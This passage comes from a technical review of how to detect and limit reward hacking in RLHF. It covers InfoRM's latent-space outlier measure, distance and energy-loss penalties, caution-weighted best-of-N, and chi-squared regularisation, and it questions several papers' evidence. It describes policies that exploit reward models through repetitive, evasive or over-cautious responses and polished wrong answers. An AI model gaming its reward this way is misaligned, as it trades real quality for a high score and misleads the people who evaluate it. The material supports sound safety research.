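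*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, rates SNGP as equal to a deep ensemble in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs, while using little more compute than a single pass. But a single SNGP model misses the uncertainty that appears when separately trained networks converge to different solutions. That may matter for reward models, since disagreement between two separately pretrained models had an AUROC of about 0.61 in the earlier estimate, not far below the 0.64 to 0.68 for distance here. The labels in that earlier estimate were also probably noisier than the benchmarks' labels.

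An ensemble baseline would have required training more reward models, but a margin baseline would have taken almost no extra work, since Xu and colleagues already had the reward model's margin and the judge's verdict for every benchmark pair. They could have sorted the pairs by margin, replaced the same number of rankings with the judge's verdicts and computed the accuracy.

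## Outliers in the reward model's latent space during policy training

Xu and colleagues tested their router under only a mild shift. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained policies until they exploited a reward model and some of their responses became repetitive, evasive or irrelevant. They then measured how far those responses were from the same policies' responses before reinforcement learning, using the latent space of InfoRM, a reward model they designed to discard information that does not help predict preferences.

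### The information bottleneck

InfoRM's encoder turns a prompt and response into a short vector s of 128 or 256 numbers, and a small network g turns s into a score. Write X for the text of a preference pair, S for its vectors and Y for the label. Training aims to maximise

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y).$$

The first term is the mutual information between the vectors and the label, which is how much knowing S reduces uncertainty about Y. The second is the information S contains about the text beyond what can be learned from the label, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this information.

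Neither term is practical to compute, so training maximises a lower bound instead. For each response, the encoder gives every coordinate k a mean $m_k$ and a standard deviation $\tau_k$, and draws s from the corresponding normal distribution. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(g(s_w)-g(s_l)\big) - \beta\,(K_w+K_l)\big], \qquad K = \tfrac12\sum_k\big(m_k^2+\tau_k^2-1-\log\tau_k^2\big).$$

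The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry objective. K is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution for a response and a standard normal distribution. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every text adds nothing to K and contains only noise. A coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 2.3 to K. At β = 0.1, the value that worked best, this lowers the objective by 0.23, so the coordinate improves the objective only if it raises the log probability of the labels by more than 0.23.

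A model that ignores the text and guesses has an objective value of −log 2, or −0.69. Any solution that beats guessing must therefore have an average $K_w + K_l$ below 6.9, which allows only about five bits of information per response.

Hacked responses might stand out in such an embedding because the penalty K pulls the vectors of the training responses towards the origin, and only features that predict preferences move them away from it. A response that takes a rewarded feature to an extreme should therefore move the vector a lot, while a harmless new greeting should hardly move it, even though the greeting could greatly increase the policy's KL divergence. But the bottleneck also discards anything that did not help to predict the training labels, so if accuracy did not help, polished but false responses will not stand out.

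The bottleneck improved the reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar data. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7% for the Llama 2 model and from 77.3% to 78.5% for the Qwen 2.5 model. On held-out pairs from the training distribution, its accuracy was about the same as an ordinary reward model's.

### The reference responses and GPT-4's labels

Miao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and trained reward models on Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons. They then trained the policies with PPO on prompts from the same Anthropic data. Each policy answered prompts from 15 datasets before and after PPO. The researchers computed the Mahalanobis distance of each response, using the mean and covariance from the responses written before PPO.

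GPT-4 judged which responses were hacked. It read one prompt and one response, with instructions to answer yes if the response severely repeated itself, refused an ordinary question out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. In one of the paper's examples, an answer about soil for cacti turns into advice on moving succulents outdoors.

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of this work, introduced these labels because there was no established way to identify overoptimised responses. GPT-4 assigned them without seeing the reward score or a second response, so they do not record reward-model errors. A repetitive answer would count as hacked even if the reward model scored it low, while a fluent, false answer probably would not count as hacked even if the reward model scored it far too high.

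### How well distance separated the responses

For all four models and all 15 datasets, hacked responses had much larger distances than normal responses from the same trained policies. The normal responses mostly overlapped with those written before reinforcement learning. This consistency is impressive, but the datasets are not independent tests because they supply new prompts to the same few policies.

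Miao and colleagues present the separation in histograms and scatter plots. They report no AUROC and no count of the unhacked responses that were far away. That count determines how useful an alarm would be. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are hacked and all 50 are beyond the threshold. If 1% of the unhacked responses are also beyond it, 84% of the flagged responses are hacked. If 10% are, only 34% of the flagged responses are hacked. False alarms matter most while hacking is still rare, which is when a developer would want to stop training.

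With Llama 2 on prompts from AlpacaFarm, only Mahalanobis distance separated hacked responses from normal ones. The two groups overlapped heavily in Euclidean distance, and cosine distance was near zero for nearly all responses. This suggests that hacked responses differ mainly in directions where the earlier responses hardly varied, since Mahalanobis distance magnifies those directions.

The separation did not appear in an ordinary reward model's embedding, where the responses were more spread out and some outliers were not hacked. Miao and colleagues conclude that the outlier pattern is specific to InfoRM, and they restrict their methods to its embedding. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances, and they do not show a histogram of Mahalanobis distances for the ordinary model. Even so, the result counts against the simple hypothesis that distance in any reward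 model's embedding reveals its failures. It also means that the measurement often involves two reward models. The clearest outliers came from policies trained against an ordinary reward model, with InfoRM used only to embed their responses.

### The share of outliers during training

Miao and colleagues track outliers throughout a training run using the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), the share of responses that are outliers. If the earlier policy's vectors are normally distributed in D dimensions, their squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-squared distribution with D degrees of freedom. A new response counts as an outlier if its squared distance is in the top 1% of that distribution.

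The outlier share stayed low early in training, then rose sharply for policies trained against an ordinary reward model. It stayed much lower with InfoRM. The earlier paper reported a similar jump between steps 600 and 700 in a different index, based on the distance from the centre of each cluster of the policy's responses to the nearest earlier response.

Miao and colleagues note that the outlier share rises just as outliers appear in the scatter plots. This is weak evidence that the share detects hacking, because both are based on the same vectors. Early stopping provides better evidence. With Llama 2, stopping when the outlier share rose gave a policy with a higher win rate than either training to the end or training with a KL penalty. A rise in the outlier share can therefore indicate that a policy as a whole is getting worse. The experiment did not compare it with simpler indicators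 such as response length, which also grew much more under the ordinary reward model.

Many responses can count as outliers without any of them being extreme. In 128 dimensions, the squared distance averages 128 and the 1% threshold is about 168. A response that is typical in every other direction must be about 6.4 standard deviations from the mean in one direction to exceed the threshold. But if the policy's responses all shift by 0.56 standard deviations in every direction, about half of them will exceed it. A modest, general change in style could therefore look like widespread reward hacking.

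The published procedure makes the threshold harder to interpret. Before the test, the researchers apply a further mapping to the vectors, partly to make hacked responses easier to distinguish. They also drop reference responses outside a high-probability region, which shrinks the covariance and so increases every distance. If the mapped vectors had two dimensions and the filter removed the outermost 10% of reference responses, a test meant to flag 1% of ordinary responses would flag about 3%.

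### Training with a distance penalty

Miao and colleagues also reduced each response's reward by γ times its distance, and γ = 0.1 worked best. The table compares InfoRM policies trained with this penalty against InfoRM policies trained with no penalty or a KL penalty. It gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the distance-penalised policy's response, then the percentage on which it preferred the other policy's. The rest were ties.

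| Policy | Helpful prompts: no penalty | Helpful prompts: KL penalty | Harmless prompts: no penalty | Harmless prompts: KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 57.0 / 13.0 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 62.4 / 16.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 32.0 / 26.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 50.7 / 15.9 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 51.2 / 17.0 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 31.6 / 27.5 |

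The distance penalty helped most on harmless prompts, where InfoRM alone still led to some hacking. On these prompts, it beat training without a penalty by 15 to 26 points and the KL penalty by 4 to 6. On helpful prompts, where InfoRM alone had already eliminated visible hacking, it beat training without a penalty by 3 to 12 points and the KL penalty by 34 to 46. This is probably because a KL penalty strong enough for the harmless prompts held the policy back on the helpful ones, while the distance penalty did not. In another test with twice as many helpful as harmless training prompts, which reduces the risk of hacking, the distance penalty beat training without a penalty by 8.7 points on harmless prompts.

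InfoRM policies with the distance penalty also beat policies trained against ensembles, but most of that lead came from the bottleneck. With the penalty, the Llama 2 policy won on 45.5% of helpful prompts and lost on 16.7% against a policy trained with the worst-case ensemble rule. Without the penalty, it won on 44.0% and lost on 17.7%. A fair comparison of distance with ensemble disagreement would need to apply both penalties to the same reward model.

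Miao and colleagues offer a proof that the distance penalty is equivalent to assuming the worst plausible reward parameters, as in the linear theory. The proof assumes that both responses in every preference pair are drawn independently from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. Under that assumption, the matrix H, built from differences between embeddings, is proportional to the covariance of that policy's responses. In the experiments, however, the policies were first trained on ShareGPT data, while the preference pairs came from Anthropic.

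Two responses to the same prompt aren't independent either. If 90% of the variance along some axis lies between prompts, the comparisons contain only a tenth of the information about that axis that the proof assumes, so it understates the uncertainty there by a factor of about three. The proof also doesn't distinguish between a separate worst case for each response and a single worst case for all of them, which is the distinction behind AdvPO.

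### Change, improvement and hacking

Because the reference set is the earlier policy's output, the distance measures how much the policy has changed, not how far a response is from the reward model's training data. For example, careful refusals may be rare in the earlier policy's output but common in Anthropic's harmless comparisons. A careful refusal would then be far from the reference set even though the reward model was trained on many similar responses. The earlier policy's typical responses, on the other hand, have ordinary distances by construction, even if they look nothing like the preference data.

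Optimisation should also increase the distance of good responses. If the score were a linear function of s, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality would give

$$D_M(s) \;\ge\; \frac{|r(s)-\bar r|}{\mathrm{sd}(r)},$$

where $D_M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, and $\bar r$ and sd(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the earlier policy's scores. A response that scores four standard deviations above the old average must then have a distance of at least 4, whether it is excellent or hacked. InfoRM's score is not linear and the policy may be optimising another model's score, so this is only a guide.

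Still, a policy can improve without producing many outliers. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy's answers to the original policy's on 57% of helpful prompts and preferred the original's on 16%, and plots of the same kind of policy showed few outliers. So distance is not just a sign that a policy has improved. Unusually large improvements might still be far away, in which case the distance penalty would discourage them. One could test this by asking judges how many of the far responses are better than the original policy's answers to the same prompts.

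A signal inside the policy also separates hacked responses from the rest. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of GPT-4 labels and measured energy loss in the policy's final layer. Energy loss is the sum of the absolute values of the activations entering that layer, minus the same sum for those leaving it, averaged over the response. It rose during training and was highest for hacked responses, but computing it doesn't involve the reward model or distance from its training data.

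A penalty on the change in energy loss also improved policies trained with InfoRM. With Llama 3, adding it gave 46% wins and 17% losses on helpful prompts, and 60% wins and 15% losses on harmless prompts. Both margins are larger than those from the distance penalty with the same model, but the two penalties come from separate papers whose training settings may differ, so the comparison doesn't show which is better. The results do suggest that the hacked responses were abnormal in several ways, and that keeping a policy close to its starting point can help even when the measure of closeness is unrelated to the reward model's training data.

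### From hacked responses to ranking errors

A detector could identify every hacked response and still predict ranking errors imperfectly. Suppose 20% of a policy's responses are hacked, every hacked response is worse than every normal one, and distance separates the two groups perfectly. If responses are paired at random, 32% of pairs are mixed, with one hacked response and one normal one. Suppose the reward model also mis-ranks a quarter of the other pairs. If it always prefers the hacked response in mixed pairs, flagging those pairs catches 65% of all errors, with an AUROC of 0.83. If it prefers the hacked response only half the time, flagging them catches 48% of errors, with an AUROC of 0.62.

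Miao and colleagues do not report how often the reward model preferred hacked responses, but they had data for more direct tests. They could have checked whether the RewardBench pairs that InfoRM mis-ranked were farther away than those it ranked correctly. The 2024 paper also included simulations in which a larger reward model supplied gold scores. They could have used those scores to check whether the outliers were the responses that the proxy overrated, without relying on GPT-4 to identify hacking.

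## Penalising unfamiliar answers in best-of-N selection

Miao and colleagues penalised unfamiliar responses while training a policy. A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and subtract a distance penalty from the scores in best-of-N selection. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this on questions with known answers, so each response could be marked right or wrong without noisy human labels or a gold reward model.

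### Prediction error as a distance

The distance is one network's error in predicting the output of another. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced the idea for reinforcement-learning agents. A target network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a vector, and a predictor network is trained to reproduce those vectors on the observations the agent has collected. The predictor should do worse on unfamiliar observations, so rewarding the agent for prediction error encourages it to explore. Yu and colleagues subtract the error from the reward instead of adding it, and call the result caution. They also replace the random target with the reward model's hidden features.

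Let T(x, y) be the hidden state after the first ten layers of the reward model, and $P_\theta(x, y)$ the predictor's output. The training loss, the distance and the penalised reward are

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\|P_\theta - T\|^2, \qquad \alpha(x,y) = \|P_\theta(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2, \qquad r_{\text{pen}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y).$$

The loss averages over responses that the policy wrote to a set of training questions. If the target vector is (1.0, 0.4) and the predictor gives (0.7, 0.8), the distance is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Unlike nearest-neighbour distance, this measure doesn't need a stored reference set, because the predictor's weights take its place.

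Yu and colleagues rescale the reward r and the distance α to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the experiments, they score each answer as (1 − λ)r − λα, where λ is a mixing weight. At λ = 0.8, one standard deviation of distance counts four times as much as one of reward. The appendix gives the main setting of λ as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but only 0.8 fits the reported accuracies.

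Here is an invented selection among three responses to one question.

| Response | Reward | Distance | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long explanation, wrong answer | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| Correct answer in the usual form | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Correct answer by an unusual method | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Selecting by reward alone gives the wrong answer, and so does adding the weak penalty. The strong penalty selects the correct answer in the usual form, even though it has the lowest reward of the three. The paper contains real cases that are just as extreme. For a question about laundry, the response with the highest reward out of 1,000 was wrong, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. For a question about a pet shop, the penalty moved a correct response from 976th to first.

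### Accuracy with 512 candidates

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model was a DeBERTa model from OpenAssistant, like the one in the Scale AI study. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on at most 5,000 of the policy's responses to questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then tested selection on new GSM8K questions, on MATH-500, whose problems are harder, and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks.

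The table gives the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in per cent.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

With 512 candidates, adding the penalty to the reward raised accuracy on GSM8K by 9.6 points. The paper's headline figure of 15.5% is the relative gain from the final result without the penalty to the best result with it. The paper also describes accuracy on GSM8K as rising steadily with N, but its table shows a fall of 1.5 points from the peak.

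The penalty alone, which ignores the reward score, accounts for 8.8 of the 9.6 points. On the other two benchmarks, it did better than the penalty and reward combined. The gap between the penalty and the reward on MATH-500 was only 3.4 points, or 17 problems out of 500. On BigBench-Hard, the differences were far too large to be due to chance.

### Changes to the target and the predictor

The choice of target matters a great deal. Yu and colleagues tested two targets, the reward model's features and those of a randomly initialised network, which the original exploration method used. The table gives GSM8K accuracy for each at N = 512.

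| λ | Reward-model features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward alone) | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.4 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 1 (penalty alone) | 79.8 | 72.9 |

At best, random features recovered 3.7 points of the accuracy lost to reward hacking, compared with 9.8 for the reward model's features. Using more of the reward model's layers also raised final accuracy, from 77% with two layers to 84% with ten on a subset of 100 questions. The outliers that Miao and colleagues found also depended on the embedding.

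Predictors that fitted the features more closely led to lower final accuracy. Those with the reward model's full architecture had a reconstruction loss of 0.127 and final accuracies of 80.2% and 78.4%, while four simplified predictors had losses between 0.242 and 0.281 and final accuracies between 81.3% and 82.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the closer-fitting predictors also learned to reconstruct the features of unfamiliar responses, which removes the signal that those responses are unfamiliar.

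*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* had already raised this objection, noting that a predictor that copied its target perfectly would have no error on any input. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the fading signal as a serious drawback in exploration too. A response's distance therefore depends on both the reference set and how well the predictor generalises. A developer can't choose a predictor by its loss, and needs some questions with known answers to tune it.

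### A theorem that puts all the error outside the reference data

Yu and colleagues prove that the penalty improves selection in a linear model. Each response is a vector y, with true reward $\theta^{*\top}y$ and learned reward $\hat\theta^\top y$. The reference responses all lie in a subspace V, as points might all lie in one plane of a three-dimensional space. Write $y_\perp$ for the part of a response perpendicular to V, and $\hat\theta_\perp$ for the same part of the learned parameters. The theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the part of a response inside V, and that the learned reward is exactly right there. It follows that

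$$\hat\theta^\top y - \theta^{*\top} y = \hat\theta_\perp^\top\, y_\perp.$$

Training on responses in V leaves the predictor's random starting weights unchanged in every perpendicular direction. In a wide enough network, the size of its error is therefore roughly proportional to the length of $y_\perp$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the reward error is at most $\|\hat\theta_\perp\|\,\|y_\perp\|$, so a large enough λ makes the penalised score a lower bound on the true reward. If the distance is exactly $\|y_\perp\|$ and $\lambda = \|\hat\theta_\perp\|$, the proof gives

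$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^*(\text{best candidate}) - r^*(\text{penalised choice})\big] \le \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\|y_\perp\|.$$

This limit does not depend on N. The shortfall of ordinary best-of-N grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N}$, so the penalised choice is better when N is large enough.

The guarantee can take a very large number of candidates to beat ordinary best-of-N. Suppose the true reward and the reward error both have a standard deviation of 1 across candidates. Ordinary best-of-N then achieves 71% of the best possible true reward at every N. With one perpendicular direction of variance 1, the guarantee beats best-of-N from roughly 200 candidates. With 100 such directions and the same total reward error, it takes about $e^{580}$ candidates. Actual performance may be much better than the guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

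In this model, ordinary best-of-N also never gets worse as N grows, so the theorem doesn't reproduce the fall in accuracy that the penalty is supposed to prevent.

A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes what the experiments would need to show. It places all the reward error in directions absent from the reference data, so distance necessarily predicts error. This excludes errors from near-ties and from biases that labellers share. Yu and colleagues describe the setting as a simplified abstraction, and the theorem usefully shows when the method would work, but it isn't evidence that reward models fail in this way.

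The GSM8K experiment doesn't match the assumption either. In the theorem, candidates can leave the subspace that contains all the reference responses. On GSM8K, the same policy wrote both the candidates and the reference responses, so a candidate is unfamiliar only if it is of a kind too rare to appear among 5,000 samples.

### Familiar answers and correct answers

The penalty could improve selection by removing responses that the reward model scores too high, or by favouring correct responses whatever their score. Only the first explanation would support the claim that distance predicts reward-model error, and several of the results point to the second.

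Yu and colleagues use the policy's own samples as a proxy for the reward model's training data. But the reward model dates from 2023 and the policy from 2024, so the reward model can't have been trained on the policy's responses. The distance therefore measures how unusual a response is for the policy. On questions that the policy usually gets right, a typical response is likely to be correct.

Selecting by the penalty alone also does better than choosing at random. With one candidate, every selection rule returns the same response, so the accuracy of a random response cannot be higher than the lowest peak accuracy in the tables, apart from sampling error. On BigBench-Hard this limit is 17.3%, and the penalty alone reached 22.1%. On GSM8K it is 77.0%, the peak for random features with no reward, and the penalty alone reached about 80%. A measure of reward error would not be expected to beat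 random choice by itself, because the reward model can accurately give a wrong answer a low score. The penalty must therefore carry some information about which answers are correct.

If distance mainly identified unreliable scores, the reward should still help choose among familiar responses, and combining it with the distance penalty should work best. This happened only on GSM8K, where the combination beat the penalty alone by 0.8 points. On BigBench-Hard, adding the reward halved accuracy, even at a quarter of the penalty's weight. Averaging a fairly good guide to correctness with a bad one would produce the same pattern.

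Much of what the penalty detects may be formatting errors. The policy was instructed to end each response with four hash signs followed by the number. Yu and colleagues note that, on easier problems, most responses contain the right answer but some break this format, and that the penalty at least filters those out. This implies that the grader counts them as wrong. The paper shows three responses with high rewards and large distances, all of which give a wrong number and omit the final line. The three familiar responses it shows are correct and include the line. These examples therefore can't show whether distance is related to wrong answers or to missing final lines.

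Even a few format failures could explain the GSM8K result. Suppose a random response is correct 77% of the time, and 5% of responses are marked wrong because they lack the final line. If the developer discards those and picks at random from the rest, accuracy is 0.77/0.95, or 81%, the same as with the penalty and the reward together. The developer could do this by searching for the hash signs, but the paper doesn't report this baseline. It also doesn't report majority voting, in which the developer picks the most common final answer. That comparison would test whether the method mostly rewards typical responses.

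Format may matter even more on BigBench-Hard. Selecting by reward alone scored 1.7%, which guessing should beat because many of the tasks are multiple-choice. Many of the selected responses were probably in a form that the grader could not parse. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K responses, so it could have favoured any candidate formatted like them.

The paper's plots of reward against familiarity are the best evidence on this question. Each plot shows all the responses to one GSM8K problem, coloured by whether they are correct. Yu and colleagues describe one group, unfamiliar responses with high rewards, as reward hacking, and another, familiar responses with low rewards, as sound responses that the reward model undervalues.

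The reward model mis-scores both groups, in opposite directions. If distance predicted reward error, both would be unfamiliar, but only the bad responses, which score too high, are unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues say the good responses score too low because they depart from the patterns that dominated the reward model's training data. If so, a response can be familiar to the predictor and unfamiliar to the reward model, and the policy's samples are a poor proxy for the training data.

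A penalty on unfamiliar answers can improve selection even when distance doesn't predict ranking errors. Suppose that half of a policy's responses are typical, that 75% of the typical responses and 25% of the unusual ones are correct, and that the reward model scores responses at random. Selecting by reward then picks a correct response 50% of the time, and selecting by familiarity does so 75% of the time. But the reward model mis-ranks half of all pairs at every distance, so distance predicts its mis-rankings with an AUROC of 0.5.

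Yu and colleagues had hundreds of graded responses to each question, so they could have tested directly whether distance predicts reward-model error. For each question, they could have paired every correct response with every incorrect one and checked whether the two responses' average distance was larger in pairs the reward model ranked wrongly than in pairs it ranked correctly. The test should not use the difference between the two distances, because familiarity would again score well for indicating the correct answer.

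### Regularising by the chi-squared divergence

An alternative is to limit how far the selected responses drift from the policy as a whole. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, select a response at random from the distribution

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\,\max\!\Big\{\frac{r(x,y)-\nu}{\beta},\,0\Big\},$$

where π is the policy, β sets the strength of the regularisation and ν makes the probabilities sum to 1. This distribution maximises the expected reward score minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence from the policy. In practice, the algorithm draws N responses, computes ν from their scores and accepts a response with a probability proportional to its weight.

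For the three invented responses, setting β = 1 gives ν = 0. The algorithm then selects the long wrong explanation (reward 2.0) with probability 2/3 and the unusual correct answer (reward 1.0) with probability 1/3, and it never selects the familiar correct answer (reward −0.5). At β = 5 the probabilities, in the same order, are 0.41, 0.34 and 0.24. Stronger regularisation makes the choice more random, but the response with the highest reward is always the most likely. The method uses no embedding, so it cannot move a familiar response ahead of one with a higher score.

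Its theoretical guarantee needs weaker assumptions than the theorem about caution. Huang and colleagues assume only that the reward model has a small root-mean-square error, $\varepsilon$, over the policy's responses. A kind of response with probability $p$ can then have an error of at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{p}$, so only rare responses can have large errors, though a rare response may still have a small one.

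In the worst case, the loss from ordinary best-of-N grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$, and even the best choice of N leaves a loss of about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Chi-squared regularisation reduces that loss to about ε times a factor that depends on how well the policy covers good responses. If ε is 0.001, the two losses are about 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring that factor, constants and logarithms.

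The measured gains were smaller. Huang and colleagues selected among up to 8,192 responses from Phi-3-Mini, using the best β for each case. On GSM8K with a small OpenAssistant reward model, ordinary best-of-N was 5.6% less accurate than the policy without selection, while the regularised method was 0.9% more accurate. With ArmoRM, the largest reward model they tried, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the regularised method gained 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks and reward models were not statistically significant.

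Yu and colleagues consider this method too conservative because it treats every departure from the policy alike. On GSM8K, they compared caution with this method and two other rules. Soft best-of-N, analysed in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026), chooses a candidate at random but favours high scores. Best-of-Poisson, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, draws a random number of candidates before selecting. Yu and colleagues plot the results without listing values, and report that caution held up best as N grew. Adding any of the other rules to caution made little difference to its stability.

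All three alternatives select answers using only the reward scores, so the comparison shows that the hidden features contain useful information missing from the final score. It doesn't show whether that information is about the reward model's errors or the correctness of the answers.

### The missing ensemble comparison

Yu and colleagues did not test an ensemble baseline, so their results cannot show whether distance works better than disagreement among an ensemble's reward models. They argue that ensembles are impractical because reward models are expensive to train and organisations usually train only one per domain.

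The version with random features is the method in the paper closest to an ensemble. But its prediction error is known to equal ensemble variance only for infinitely wide networks, and an ensemble of reward models would learn from preference data instead of random targets. The poor results with random features are therefore weak evidence against ensemble disagreement.

A real ensemble would have needed no new training. The paper reports best-of-N results on GSM8K for three reward models: the OpenAssistant model and two small Skywork models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Yu and colleagues could have put the three sets of scores on a common scale and, for each answer, subtracted the standard deviation from the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs, as these three do. But accuracy fell at large N with all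 three, so they may share a preference for long explanations, which would not show up as disagreement between their scores.
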